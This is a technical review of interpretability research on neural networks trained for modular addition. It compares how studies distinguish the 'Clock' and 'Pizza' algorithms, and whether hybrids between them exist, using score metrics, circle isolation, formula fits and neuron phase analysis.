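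Some of the networks that failed had embeddings in three-dimensional patterns resembling Lissajous curves, the looping figures made by plotting waves of different frequencies against each other. Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of these networks to future work. In *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), Tan, Gai and Zhang later studied the geometry of networks trained on modular arithmetic more generally. They argue that the structure of the task determines how a network arranges its representations of the possible answers, in contrast to a standard prediction for classifiers, under which p possible answers end up as p equally separated points in p − 1 dimensions.

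Some of the rejected networks may be more regular than the test suggests. If two circles have the same radius, the embeddings vary equally in all four of their dimensions, and the principal components can point in any directions within them. A component may then mix two frequencies even though both circles are perfect. A network fails if all four components turn just over 4° toward the other circle, because this moves 0.5% of each component's variation to the wrong frequency. The number of networks that failed for this reason is unknown.

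Without the filter, the plots are visibly noisier and the two clusters stand out less. The filter also changes which settings the plots represent, because non-circular networks appeared at low attention rates and were more common in deeper models. The share of Pizzas among the plotted points is therefore not their share among all trained networks. The claim that Clocks and Pizzas dominate applies to about a third of the one-layer runs and about a tenth of the deeper ones.

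This is a serious gap for the question of blends, because a network entirely outside the catalog would probably have unusual embeddings, and the filter would remove it before anyone looked at its scores.

### Recomputing the scores on every triple

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated both scores for networks they trained themselves. They used all 205,379 triples instead of a sample of 100, which removes the sampling error from gradient symmetricity. They recorded how much each score varied within a network as well as its average.

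The comparison covered four architectures. Two were the transformers from the ends of the sweep, with attention rates of 0 and 1. The other two had no attention. One added the two embeddings, and the other concatenated them (placed them end to end), so that each input had its own weights. Networks that added the embeddings had the high gradient symmetricity and low distance irrelevance expected of a Pizza, and networks that concatenated them had the reverse. The two transformer designs scored between these extremes and overlapped substantially with each other. Networks with learned attention covered an especially wide range, and neither score was always enough to identify which of the two designs a transformer had.

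Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured the overlap using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two clouds of points. It compares the similarity of points within each cloud with the similarity of points across the two clouds. Identical distributions have a distance of 0, and the maximum with the similarity function used here is √2, or about 1.41.

| Architectures compared | Gradient symmetricity distance | Distance irrelevance distance |
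|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention and learned attention | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Added embeddings and uniform attention | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Added embeddings and learned attention | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Added and concatenated embeddings | 1.347 | 1.249 |

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two transformers are "very close to each other under all metrics", and elsewhere they call them "nearly the same". This is a reasonable description for distance irrelevance, but not for gradient symmetricity, where the distance is 0.775. That is more than half of the maximum, and they label it a "very strong difference" in their table. The transformers are closer to each other than to either attention-free design, but that is a weaker claim. The main evidence for "nearly the same" is a separate comparison of neuron phases in 703 networks.

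Both distances in the table also contradict their remark that uniform attention is closer to adding the embeddings than learned attention is. This may be partly due to the measure itself. It can give two tight clusters that do not overlap a nearly maximal distance even if the gap between them is small, while a widely scattered cluster gets a lower value because it overlaps a little with everything.

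Uniform attention differs from plain addition in Zhong and colleagues' transformers because the network reads its answer at b's position, where a skip connection carries b's embedding past the attention layer. The neurons therefore receive the sum of the two processed embeddings plus an extra copy of b. This gives even a uniform-attention network some room to treat the inputs differently, which may be why Model A scored 99.37% and not 100%.

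Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that both scores instead measure whether the neurons' phases for a and b match. A simple neuron's input is cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), and its gradients for the two embeddings differ by the angle φ − φ′. Matching phases therefore produce both identical gradients and the Pizza's envelope, while unrelated phases produce neither. Networks with learned attention would then vary in their scores because they separate the two phases to different degrees.

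This account explains well why the concatenated networks score like Clocks even though they have no attention to multiply with. Zhong and colleagues had seen the same thing in their own concatenated design. It had very high distance irrelevance, and in the one circular example they plotted, its logit pattern was similar to the Clock's but not identical. A network can therefore have high distance irrelevance without being a Clock that works through attention. If the phase account is right, a middling score could mean that the phases match loosely and that the network has no separate Clock and Pizza circuits.

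The overlap between the transformers is weaker evidence against the scores themselves. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count it as a failure when a score can't separate the two architectures, but the scores were meant to separate algorithms. The Pizza that Zhong and colleagues found with full attention would count as a failure by that standard, even though both scores describe it consistently.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained the learned-attention networks with three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of the uniform-attention ones. Some of the difference in gradient symmetricity could therefore come from those settings rather than from attention. They used only attention rates of 0 and 1, as McCracken and colleagues had, so the exhaustive scores do not cover the middle of the sweep, where Zhong and colleagues expected to find hybrids.

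## Testing each frequency separately

Much of the ambiguity in gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance comes from adding all of a network's frequencies together. A frequency split concerns individual circles, so the natural test is to examine them one at a time.

### Circle isolation

Zhong and colleagues introduced a simple way to do this, which they call circle isolation. It works on a finished network, without retraining:

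1. Find the principal components of the embeddings and pair up those that form a circle. In a network with clean circles, the first and second components make one circle, the third and fourth make another, and so on.
2. Replace every number's embedding with its projection onto one pair, so that only two dimensions carry any information. Leave all the other weights alone.
3. Run the reduced network on every input pair. Record which answers are right, and arrange the correct answers' logits in a grid, with a row for each value of a−b and a column for each value of a+b.
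4. Compare the logits of all candidates with the Clock's formula and the Pizza's formula at that circle's frequency.

A Pizza produces horizontal bands in the grid, because its correct logit depends only on a−b. An ideal Clock produces a uniform grid.

Model A, the reference Pizza with uniform attention, gave nearly the same result at each of its three main frequencies. The table shows how much of the variation in the isolated logits each formula explains. It also includes the companion circles at twice the main frequencies (doubling 44 gives 88, which is 29 modulo 59).

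| Main frequency | Clock's fit | Pizza's fit | Companion's frequency | Companion's fit to its own formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 75.4% | 99.2% | 34 | 97.6% |
| 3 | 75.6% | 99.2% | 6 | 97.2% |
| 44 | 75.4% | 99.3% | 29 | 97.7% |

None of the three main circles looks like a Clock, so Model A has no frequency split.

Accuracy is harder to interpret. Model A's 32.8% with one circle is compatible with the Pizza's formula, even though the formula would answer every pair correctly in exact arithmetic. With p = 59, the second-highest logit is only 0.6% below the correct answer's, so small errors anywhere in the network can change the answer. The accuracy of an isolated circle therefore mostly measures precision. The pattern of errors is more useful, because Model A's accuracy drops to zero at certain values of a−b, as expected for a Pizza.

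For three circles, Zhong and colleagues report 91.4% accuracy when they keep only the first six principal components and 99.7% when they remove the companion circles. They do not explain the difference. It may arise because keeping six components discards the smaller embedding dimensions, while removing the companions leaves them in place.

Model B, the reference Clock with learned attention, reached 100% accuracy with its first six components alone. Its accuracy after isolation did not vary with a−b, as expected of a Clock. Its correct logits did vary with a+b. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the network adds the angles almost without noise, so that all pairs with the same sum reach the same point, and that the final scoring step becomes uneven once the other circles are removed. They published no fits to the two formulas for Model B, so these patterns are the evidence for calling each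 of its circles a Clock.

Isolating a frequency also changes the network being tested. A neuron that takes input from two circles behaves differently when one is removed, and so do learned attention weights, which can depend on every circle. One cross-check is to extract each frequency's envelope from the full logits of the intact network. If frequency 17 has a Pizza's envelope in isolation but a flat one in the intact network, something outside that circle is contributing to the flat envelope.

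### The companion circles

Zhong and colleagues call the companion circles "accompanying pizzas", but these work differently from the main circles. Each companion circle adds the term −cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c)) to the logits, where w comes from the main circle. This term contains no absolute value. On the doubled circle, the midpoint of the two inputs already lies on the line at angle w(a+b), so the network can extract it with fixed weights and no nonlinear step.

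A companion lowers the right answer's score for all pairs less than a quarter turn apart on the main circle, so Model A gets only 16.7% of pairs right when it uses just its three companions.

The companion circles seem to matter more early in training. In a uniform-attention network after 600 passes through the data, removing one companion circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%, a larger drop than removing all three caused in the finished Model A. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the main circles grow from lucky starting values, that the companions then form to repair nearly opposite pairs, and that weight decay later shrinks the companions because the network no longer needs them much. The two measurements are consistent with this explanation but are weak evidence for it.

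A companion could easily be mistaken for a second algorithm, because it has its own circle and formula and runs alongside the main Pizza. At the main circle's frequency, the Clock's formula would explain none of a pure companion's logits, and the Pizza's formula would explain only 18%, with the sign reversed. A researcher who knew only the Clock and the Pizza would have to record three of Model A's six circles as unknown. These three circles are not Clocks, because they add the inputs and never multiply them.

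### A Pizza pattern that fades

Zhong and colleagues also isolated components in training snapshots of a network with learned attention, which let them see its early Pizza-like pattern fade.

The early pattern probably arises because learned attention starts out almost uniform. Attention weights come from scores that are usually small before training, so each input at first gets close to half the weight. The part of the attention output that can perform multiplication stays near zero until training makes the weights vary. Until then, the network has roughly the architecture of Model A, which learns the Pizza.

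If the pattern faded at a frequency that stayed in use throughout, the network was a blend for part of its training, and this would be the closest thing to observing one directly. But the snapshots follow principal components, not frequencies, and Zhong and colleagues warn that the early components may not be circles at all. The leading component may also have a different frequency from one snapshot to the next, so a Clock may simply have replaced a Pizza. They showed snapshots from one training run and published no fits for it.

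### The evidence for a frequency split

Zhong and colleagues suggest a frequency split in two sentences, under a heading that begins "Possibly hybrid algorithms". They infer that in-between networks exist because their scores change continuously. They offer the split as one way to build such a network but give no example.

Their paper shows circle isolation for Models A and B and for four other finished networks. They identify three of the four as Pizzas: the wide transformer with full attention, a transformer with separate embeddings for its two inputs, and a network without attention. The fourth is the concatenated network whose pattern only resembles the Clock's. They do not describe any of the six as using different algorithms at different circles, or present any as coming from the middle of the attention-rate sweep, where hybrids would be most likely.

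McCracken and colleagues later cite the suggestion as a finding, perhaps partly because of the abstract by Zhong and colleagues. The abstract mentions "parallel implementations of multiple such algorithms", which sounds like a Clock running beside a Pizza, but in the body of the paper the parallel implementations are several copies of the Pizza.

No later study appears to have demonstrated a frequency split either. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues come closest to the right method, because they group neurons by frequency before analyzing them. But their main statistics combine neurons from hundreds of networks. A network with a Clock at one frequency and a Pizza at another would add some spread to those statistics, but nobody could tell that both came from the same network. For the two trained models they downloaded from Zhong and colleagues, they plot the neurons of only one frequency per model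 (17 for the Pizza and 21 for the Clock), which can't reveal a split. McCracken and colleagues plot how separate frequency groups contribute to the logits, but for one Pizza model and one Clock model, not for a suspected hybrid.

The frequency split remains a reasonable guess that nobody has confirmed. The published isolation results don't rule it out, because they come from networks where such a split was least likely.

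### Why a good fit can mislead

A researcher who examines the middle of the sweep will probably start by fitting the two formulas to each circle, as in the table for Model A. The results need careful interpretation because the formulas overlap heavily.

At one frequency, both formulas have the form envelope × cos(w(a+b−c)). The wave averages zero over the candidates c, and its average square is ½ whatever the value of a−b, so it drops out of the comparison. The share of variance that a formula with envelope F explains in logits with envelope E is

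fit = (average of E × F)² / (average of E² × average of F²)

where the averages run over all values of a−b. The Clock's envelope is 1 and the Pizza's is u = |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. Over evenly spaced angles, u averages 2/π and u² averages ½, so

fit = (2/π)² / ½ = 8/π² ≈ 0.81

The Clock's formula therefore explains 81% of a perfect Pizza's logits, and the Pizza's formula explains the same share of a perfect Clock's. A fit of 81% is not strong evidence for either algorithm, because the wrong one can fit that well.

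For the halfway envelope, ½ + ½u, the average is 0.818, the average square is 0.693 and the average product with u is 0.568. The Clock's fit is 0.818²/0.693, or 97%, and the Pizza's is 0.568²/(0.693 × ½), or 93%. Both fits are high enough that a researcher who tried only one formula would accept it. A researcher who compared the two would choose the Clock, even though each algorithm supplies half of the envelope's maximum.

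Model A's two fits together rule out a blend in which a Clock supplies 15% of the maximum (λ = 0.85). The Pizza fit of 99.2% alone would allow a Clock contribution of up to that size, but that blend would raise the Clock's fit to 87%, and the measured value is about 75%.

The 75% is also lower than the 81% expected of a perfect Pizza, so Model A's envelope must vary more than the formula allows. Biases, the constants that neurons add to their inputs, could cause this. In the attention-free Pizza network whose weights Zhong and colleagues print, all 44 neurons serving one circle have a positive bias. A neuron with a positive bias never switches off when its input is weak, so it stops acting like an absolute value for nearly opposite pairs. If β is the bias as a fraction of the neuron's strongest input, the envelope becomes proportional to

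u × (1 − β²/u²)^(3/2)

when u is greater than β, and zero otherwise. With β = 0.15, the Clock's fit is 75% and the Pizza's is 99%, about what Model A gave. Whether Model A's neurons have biases of this size is a separate question, but the deviation is in the opposite direction from a blend with the Clock.

### Measuring what the Pizza adds

A better test is to fit the Clock's waves first, then add the Pizza's and see how much more variance the combined fit explains. The first fit already accounts for the shared 81%, so the gain measures only the variance that a constant envelope can't reproduce.

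Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) used this test in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, a study of how the training method affects the number of neurons a network uses for modular addition. They had to check that the algorithm stayed the same as the method changed. Their main network, for p = 31, was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and separate input weights for a and b. They held out 40% of the pairs and checked 13 training methods.

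The researchers first confirmed on artificial logits that the Clock and Pizza formulas overlap. Each formula explained 0.81 of the variance in logits built from the other. Adding the Pizza's waves to the Clock's raised the fraction of variance explained by 0.19 on synthetic Pizza logits and by 0.001 on noise. In the trained networks, the increase was never more than 0.0012.

The next table gives the gains the formulas predict at one frequency. The last row is for a Pizza with a doubled-frequency correction half as strong as its main term.

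| Envelope | Clock's fit | Pizza's fit | Gain from adding the Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock (λ = 0) | 100% | 81% | 0 |
| λ = ¼ | 99% | 87% | 0.007 |
| Half-way (λ = ½) | 97% | 93% | 0.034 |
| λ = ¾ | 91% | 98% | 0.091 |
| Pizza (λ = 1) | 81% | 100% | 0.19 |
| Corrected Pizza | 98% | 75% | 0.003 |

A half-way blend gains less than a fifth as much as a pure Pizza, so the gain is not a mixing proportion. But even fairly weak blends raise it. If every frequency had the same λ and the logits contained nothing else, a gain of 0.0012 would correspond to λ = 0.11. Other variation in the logits reduces the gain, so with as much of it as Sager and colleagues found, λ could be as high as 0.17.

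The test can also detect a frequency split. For one Pizza and n Clocks with equal amplitudes, the gain is 0.095/(n + ½). The networks that Sager and colleagues trained in the ordinary way needed about seven frequencies to recover 95% of their accuracy. With one Pizza and six Clocks, the gain would be 0.015, or about 0.008 after dilution, still well above what they measured.

However, the total gain does not distinguish a split from an intermediate envelope. In the three-frequency toy network, the gain is 0.038 for the split version and 0.034 for the half-way version. To tell them apart, the researcher has to look at the fitted coefficients for each frequency. The Pizza's coefficient is 1 at frequency 17 and 0 at the other two in the split version, and ½ at all three in the half-way version.

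The last row of the table shows a more serious weakness. The correction flattens the Pizza's envelope so much that the Clock's waves fit nearly all of it, leaving little for the Pizza's waves to explain. At a strength of 0.45, the gain is exactly zero, although the network still only adds its inputs. A correction of strength 0.37 would produce almost exactly the fits that Yip and colleagues measured in their Pizza network, 98% for the Clock and 86% for the Pizza. The predicted gain for such a network is only 0.007, the same as for a blend with λ = ¼, which is mostly Clock. Adding the companion's wave, cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c)), to the fit as a third term would distinguish the two cases if the logits are clean enough.

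Sager and colleagues had a second reason to rule out the Pizza. The networks they tested with both statistics showed no visible dependence on a−b. Distance irrelevance in these networks was between 0.976 and 0.990, and with p = 31, random variation unrelated to a−b would score about 0.98, because each group contains only 31 pairs.

### What the Clock's waves leave unexplained

Even without a Pizza, most of these networks are not described well by the Clock's formula. The waves in a+b−c explained 0.57 of the logit variance under ordinary training. They explained 0.42 when Sager and colleagues equalized the size of the learning signal across neurons, and 0.90 under a method that replaces the usual error signal with a feedback controller. Individual networks trained with the ten other methods had values between 0.42 and 0.68.

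The part of the logits that the waves explain is enough to do the task. For ordinary and equalized training, Sager and colleagues fitted the waves to the logits of the training pairs only, then used the fitted function, without the network, to answer the held-out pairs. Every answer was correct in every run, and the correct answer led the highest-scoring wrong answer by an average of 6.1 to 6.8. They report this check only for those two methods.

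This shows that the waves carry the answer, but it would not distinguish a Clock from a Pizza. The best Clock fit to a pure Pizza has 2/π of the amplitude and also peaks at the right answer for every pair. The gain and distance irrelevance are needed to tell the two apart.

The remaining variance could come from a second algorithm outside the catalog. To check, Sager and colleagues compared the residuals of networks trained on the same pairs from different random starting weights. The residuals correlated at only 0.235, so the researchers concluded there is little evidence of a second computation shared across networks.

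The conclusion is fair as worded, but the test is weak. Two networks that run the same algorithm at different frequencies have uncorrelated logits, because the product of two waves with different frequencies averages to zero. The full logits of these networks correlated at only 0.446, even though the networks use the same kind of periodic computation. A second algorithm whose frequencies varied randomly between networks could therefore leave residuals that hardly correlate. Conversely, the small correlation between residuals may come from the shared training pairs, if the networks process those pairs differently from unseen ones. A stronger test would look for structure within each network's residual, such as concentration in a few waves.

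The architecture also limits what these results show about blends. The two inputs enter through separate weights, as in the concatenated networks that Zhong and colleagues found to have high distance irrelevance, so nothing favors the Pizza algorithm. A transformer with an attention rate near the boundary between the two algorithms would be a much better candidate for a blend. Fitting both sets of waves and the companion's, one frequency at a time, requires only the network's logits on all 3,481 pairs, and would show directly whether the network contains any of the hybrids that Zhong and colleagues suspected.

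## Looking at neurons and layers within one frequency

A network that only adds its inputs can have logits that look like a Clock's, so researchers have also examined the neurons that work at a single frequency. They found evidence of an intermediate type of network that the catalog doesn't list. Its neurons treat a and b slightly differently, and the difference can be anywhere from the Pizza's to the Clock's.

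### Sorting neurons by frequency

To find a neuron's frequency, a researcher records the neuron's input (before ReLU) for every pair of numbers (a, b) and arranges the results in a grid, with a row for each a and a column for each b. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites the grid as a sum of waves, and the neuron's frequency is the frequency of the strongest wave. Neurons with the same frequency form a group. In the main network of Yip and colleagues, the groups had frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

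Groups at different frequencies are hard to compare by eye, so McCracken and colleagues relabel the numbers to give every group a frequency of 1. With p = 59 and frequency 17, they multiply every number by 7, because 7 × 17 = 119, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 59. After the relabeling, neighbors in the grid are also neighbors on the circle. Neurons from an attention-free network, from Model A (the reference Pizza) and from Model B (the reference Clock) then look nearly the same.

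The shape they share is that of a simple neuron, whose input is

cos(wa + φ_a) + cos(wb + φ_b)

A neuron's output weight for candidate c is proportional to cos(wc + φ_a + φ_b). The phases φ_a and φ_b may differ, but the output phase is always their sum.

Each wave in a simple neuron is first-order, meaning it depends on one input. A second-order wave, such as cos(w(a+b)), expands into products of a's coordinates and b's coordinates. Only learned attention can multiply these coordinates before the first layer of ReLU neurons, so a second-order wave in a first-layer neuron's input is direct evidence of multiplication, the Clock's characteristic operation.

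Trained neurons do not always settle on one frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows this for a lone neuron trained on the task. In a small simulation with p = 7, *Probability-Signature Dynamics* found that only about half of 50 neurons developed a dominant frequency. Single-frequency neurons seem more common in larger networks partly because weight decay removes the others. In the same paper's networks with p = 113 and 2,000 neurons, most neurons shrank toward zero, and the few that grew had one strong frequency.

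### What the fits found in each layer

To test the simple-neuron model, McCracken and colleagues trained 500 copies of each architecture with one layer of neurons at each of four widths, from 512 to about 16,000 neurons. One frequency described most neurons well. Some neurons in the narrower networks also had a weaker second frequency, but this became less common as width increased. Nanda and colleagues had instead described the neurons with second-order waves.

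McCracken and colleagues used a stricter test for networks with one to four layers. They replaced each neuron's input with its best fit and checked whether the network still answered every pair correctly. They repeated this over a grid of learning rates and weight decays, with ten networks for each combination.

In attention-free networks, first-order waves could replace the neurons in every layer without any loss of accuracy. In transformers, first-order waves were enough only in the first layer. In later layers, some neurons had first-order waves, some had second-order waves and some had both. The proportions depended on the training settings, and under a few settings almost all second-layer neurons were first-order.

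A small class of neurons, called "fine-tuning" neurons, fits neither description. They combine several multiples of one frequency, such as 7, 14, 21, 28, 35 and 42 in a network with p = 91. They appeared in about a quarter of the attention-free runs. McCracken and colleagues tested their importance in one network, where deleting a whole group of four made little difference to accuracy.

In their workshop paper, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report the same layered pattern in networks with uniform and learned attention. They label the first-layer neurons "Pizza" and the later second-order waves "Clock". If the labels are right, every such network combines the two algorithms, whatever its attention rate.

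A Pizza also produces second-order waves, but the two sources should leave different traces. The Pizza's envelope, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, is itself a sum of waves, beginning with

2/π + (4/(3π)) cos(w(a−b))

Multiplying this by cos(w(a+b)) gives a wave in a+b, along with waves in 2a and 2b that are each one-third as large. A Clock's multiplication gives only the wave in a+b. The published fits for later layers combine waves in a+b with waves in a and b at the same frequency, so they don't distinguish a Clock from a Pizza. A further fit with waves in 2a and 2b would distinguish them, unless the Pizza has a strong doubled-frequency correction, which cancels those waves.

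### How a layer of neurons produces the Pizza's logits

When a network adds the embeddings before any neuron acts on them, each simple neuron has equal phases. If φ is the shared phase, the neuron's input is

2 cos(w(a−b)/2) × cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)

The logits require a wave in w(a+b), which is twice the angle in this formula. Yip and colleagues showed that a group of neurons doubles the angle by approximating an integral.

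For one input pair and one candidate c, leave out the factor that depends on a−b, which is the same for every neuron. Each neuron then contributes its ReLU output times its output weight:

ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ)

This product forms a curve when plotted against φ, and each neuron contributes one rectangle under it. The curve's value at the neuron's phase sets the rectangle's height, and the overall size of the neuron's weights sets its width. The sum of the neurons' contributions therefore approximates the area under the curve.

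The exact area takes only a little trigonometry. ReLU gives zero on half of the circle, so only the phases for which x = w(a+b)/2 + φ lies between −90° and 90° matter. For those phases, the product equals

½ cos(w(c−a−b) + x) + ½ cos(w(c−a−b) + 3x)

The first term integrates over x to cos(w(a+b−c)), and the second to −⅓ cos(w(a+b−c)). Their sum, ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), is the Clock's logit up to a constant factor.

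The omitted factor, cos(w(a−b)/2), scales this result. When the factor is negative, ReLU keeps the other half of the circle, but the area there is the same, so the logits are scaled only by the factor's absolute value, which is the Pizza's envelope.

The approximation needs phases that cover the circle fairly evenly. In the main network's group at frequency 12, neighboring phases were about 3° apart on average, with a standard deviation almost as large. This coverage was good enough to keep the errors small when Yip and colleagues measured them by running every input.

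They also bounded the error using only the weights. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, which limits how far each rectangle can be from the area it represents. The bounds on the relative error ranged from 0.48 to 0.70 across the four frequencies. These bounds are loose, but any value below 1 shows that the integral explains part of the layer's output for all inputs.

The account holds for most, but not all, of the 151 trained networks. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Of those 100, 78 had output phases that closely followed twice the input phase at every frequency, and 54 had roughly uniform phases. Across the 100 networks, the sums were within 10% of the integrals in 82% of the 358 frequency groups.

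He and colleagues studied a simpler version in which squaring replaces ReLU. Each neuron then contributes the desired wave, cos(w(a+b−c)), and two unwanted ones, 2cos(wc + 2φ) and cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ). The factor cos²(w(a−b)/2) multiplies all three. The unwanted waves depend on the neuron's phase φ, so they cancel when the phases are evenly spread. Three equally strong neurons with evenly spaced phases would be enough to cancel them. In their trained network, which had 512 neurons and p = 23, the phases within a group were close to evenly spread.

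### Neurons that add and multiply

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that, under learned attention, some first-layer neurons receive a first-order wave in each number plus a second-order wave in a+b, all at the same frequency. A few such neurons produced faint patches away from the a = b diagonal in Model B's summed activity. The researchers describe attention here as a nonlinear layer too weak to give every neuron a second-order wave.

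Such a neuron combines the Pizza's operation with the Clock's, which makes it the most direct evidence so far for a blend at a single frequency. The integral shows what a whole group of these neurons would do. Suppose that every neuron's input includes an extra wave γ cos(w(a+b) + 2φ), where γ is its size relative to each first-order wave. The x/2 part of ReLU passes the extra wave on to the logits unchanged, and the |x|/2 part produces almost the same Pizza envelope as before. For small γ, the combined envelope is roughly proportional to

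|cos(w(a−b)/2)| + 1.18γ

This is the envelope interpolated between the two algorithms, with λ = 1/(1 + 1.18γ). When γ = 0.2, λ is about 0.81, and the envelope for opposite inputs is about 19% of its value for equal inputs.

The effect in real networks could be much smaller. The calculation assumes that every neuron in the group has the second-order wave and that the wave's phase matches the neuron's output phase. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues mention this wave in only some neurons and do not report how large it is.

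### From the Pizza to the Clock by spreading the phases

A network can also reach the Clock's logits with simple neurons alone. Let a neuron's two phases differ by δ = φ_a − φ_b. Its input becomes

2 cos((w(a−b) + δ)/2) × cos((w(a+b) + φ_a + φ_b)/2)

The second factor works as it did before. When the sums φ_a + φ_b are evenly spread, the neurons together produce cos(w(a+b−c)). The first factor now depends on δ, so neurons with different values of δ have different envelopes, and the group's envelope is their average:

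E(a−b) = average over neurons of |cos((w(a−b) + δ)/2)|

This is calculated from the simple-neuron model, not measured. The calculation assumes many neurons of equal strength, with phase sums evenly spread at every value of δ.

If every δ is zero, the result is the Pizza's envelope. If δ is uniform over the whole circle, the average is 2/π (about 0.64) for every input pair, so the envelope is flat. The logits then match the Clock's, even though the network never multiplied a's coordinates by b's before the ReLU layer.

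Trained networks come close to both ends. The network in He et al. adds its inputs, so its input phases are equal by design. The networks in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* have separate weights for a and b, and their output phases settle at the sum of the two input phases. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same rule for a network of 1,024 neurons adding numbers modulo 15. In that network, the two input phases were independent of each other and uniformly distributed across neurons.

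Small groups of neurons can also spread their phases evenly. In an attention-free network, McCracken and colleagues found a group of 14 neurons whose pairs of phases formed a neat grid. Only about half of the groups were this regular, and the researchers could not explain why the other half looked more random.

For a case between the two ends, suppose δ is uniform between −90° and 90°. For equal inputs, the envelope is the average of cos(δ/2), which is 0.90. For opposite inputs, it is the average of |sin(δ/2)|, which is 0.37. The envelope for hours 1 and 7, which are opposite on a 12-hour face and which the plain Pizza cannot add, would therefore be 41% of the envelope for equal inputs.

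A Clock and a Pizza running side by side at one frequency could also give opposite inputs an envelope 41% as large as for equal inputs, but the rest of the envelope would differ. With phases spread over ±90°, all pairs up to a quarter turn apart have exactly the Pizza's envelope, scaled down by a constant, and the flattening affects only pairs farther apart. At a quarter turn, the envelope is 0.71 of its value for equal inputs, whereas it would be 0.83 in the side-by-side version. Plotting the measured envelope against the Pizza's could distinguish the two, provided the logits are clean enough.

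The values of δ can also show whether a group contains two mechanisms at one frequency. If half the neurons had equal phases and the other half had unrelated ones, a histogram of δ would show a sharp peak on a flat background. A single broad hump would suggest one mechanism with loosely matched phases.

Squaring makes the intermediate envelope especially simple. If the values of δ are symmetric around zero, the average is exactly

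½ (1 + M cos(w(a−b)))

where M is the average of cos δ. M is 1 for equal phases, 0 for unrelated phases and 0.64 for the ±90° example.

This affects the logits of networks that use every frequency. He and colleagues proved that, with equal phases, the logits have a peak at the correct answer and two peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For inputs 2 and 5, the highest peak is at 7, with smaller ones at 4 and 10. Extending their formula to unequal phases makes the extra peaks M/2 times as high as the correct one, so one could measure the phase spread directly from the peak heights in the logits.

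### Discs and tori

The spread of the phases also changes the shape of a group's activity. For each input pair, the inputs to a group of m neurons are m numbers, which give a point in m-dimensional space. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied the shape formed by the points for all p² pairs.

If every neuron has the same phase for a and b, each neuron's input is a weighted sum of only two quantities, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are twice the midpoint's coordinates, so the points fill a flat disc, as in the Pizza. If the phases differ, the neurons' inputs depend on all four of cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). Then a and b each have their own circle, and the two circles together form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Projecting the torus onto the two sums gives the disc.

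Their theorem states that every group forms one of these two shapes if the neurons are simple, the group contains at least two of them, the phases for a and b follow the same distribution, and the pairs of phases cover a region with positive area. Taken literally, the last condition excludes the disc, because equal phases lie on a line, but the proof only requires the phases to vary continuously.

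The theorem separates groups with equal phases from all others. The second case is labeled "phase independence", even when the phases differ by only half a degree. Such a group forms a torus, but an extremely flat one. The theorem therefore gives the number of dimensions but not how much the points spread along each one, which is what matters for a blend.

Under the simple-neuron model, the share of a neuron's variance that lies in the disc's two dimensions is cos²(δ/2), or (1 + cos δ)/2. The average share over the group is (1 + M)/2. When M is positive and the phase sums are evenly spread, the first two principal components explain this same share of the variance. The table gives the calculated values for δ distributed uniformly within various ranges.

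| Range of δ | Envelope, equal inputs | Envelope, opposite inputs | Opposite as a share of equal | Variance in first two components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (Pizza) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% | 100% |
| ±20° | 0.99 | 0.09 | 9% | 99% |
| ±45° | 0.97 | 0.19 | 20% | 95% |
| ±90° | 0.90 | 0.37 | 41% | 82% |
| ±135° | 0.78 | 0.52 | 67% | 65% |
| ±180° (flat) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 100% | 50% |

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured this share for one group in each of four networks. In the attention-free network that concatenated its embeddings, the first four components each explained about 25% of the variance, which matches the bottom row. In the other three networks (the one that added its embeddings, Model A and Model B), the first two components together explained over 99%. They call the result for Model B surprising, since nobody had described a disc in the reference Clock before.

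The summed activity of the neurons followed a similar pattern. In the same three networks, it was highest when a and b were close on the circle and fell as they moved apart. In the concatenated network, it was nearly even.

### The 703-network study

Four groups of neurons are a small sample, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of the four architectures, all with a single layer of 512 neurons. They recorded the input pair that activated each neuron most strongly. A simple neuron is most active where both of its cosines peak, so that point lies on the a = b diagonal when the two phases are equal and off it when they differ.

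In networks that added the embeddings, every neuron peaked on the diagonal. The peaks spread slightly off the diagonal under uniform attention and a little more under learned attention. In networks that concatenated the embeddings, the peaks spread widely over the grid. The skip connection may explain the deviation under uniform attention.

To compare the architectures, they calculated the maximum mean discrepancy between the distributions of distances from the diagonal. They did this for the peaks and for each neuron's center of activity, an average position weighted by how strongly the neuron responds to each pair.

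| Architectures compared | Distance using peaks | Distance using centers |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform and learned attention | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Added embeddings and uniform attention | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Added embeddings and learned attention | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Concatenated embeddings and uniform attention | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Concatenated embeddings and learned attention | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Added and concatenated embeddings | 0.95 | 0.91 |

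The top row is good evidence that the two transformer designs have similar phases, and it shows a much closer match than the recomputed whole-network scores did. The evidence that both designs also resemble plain addition is weaker. The transformers' peaks are closer to those of the added networks, but their centers are slightly closer to those of the concatenated networks. The measure may exaggerate the distance from the added networks, whose peaks all sit exactly on the diagonal.

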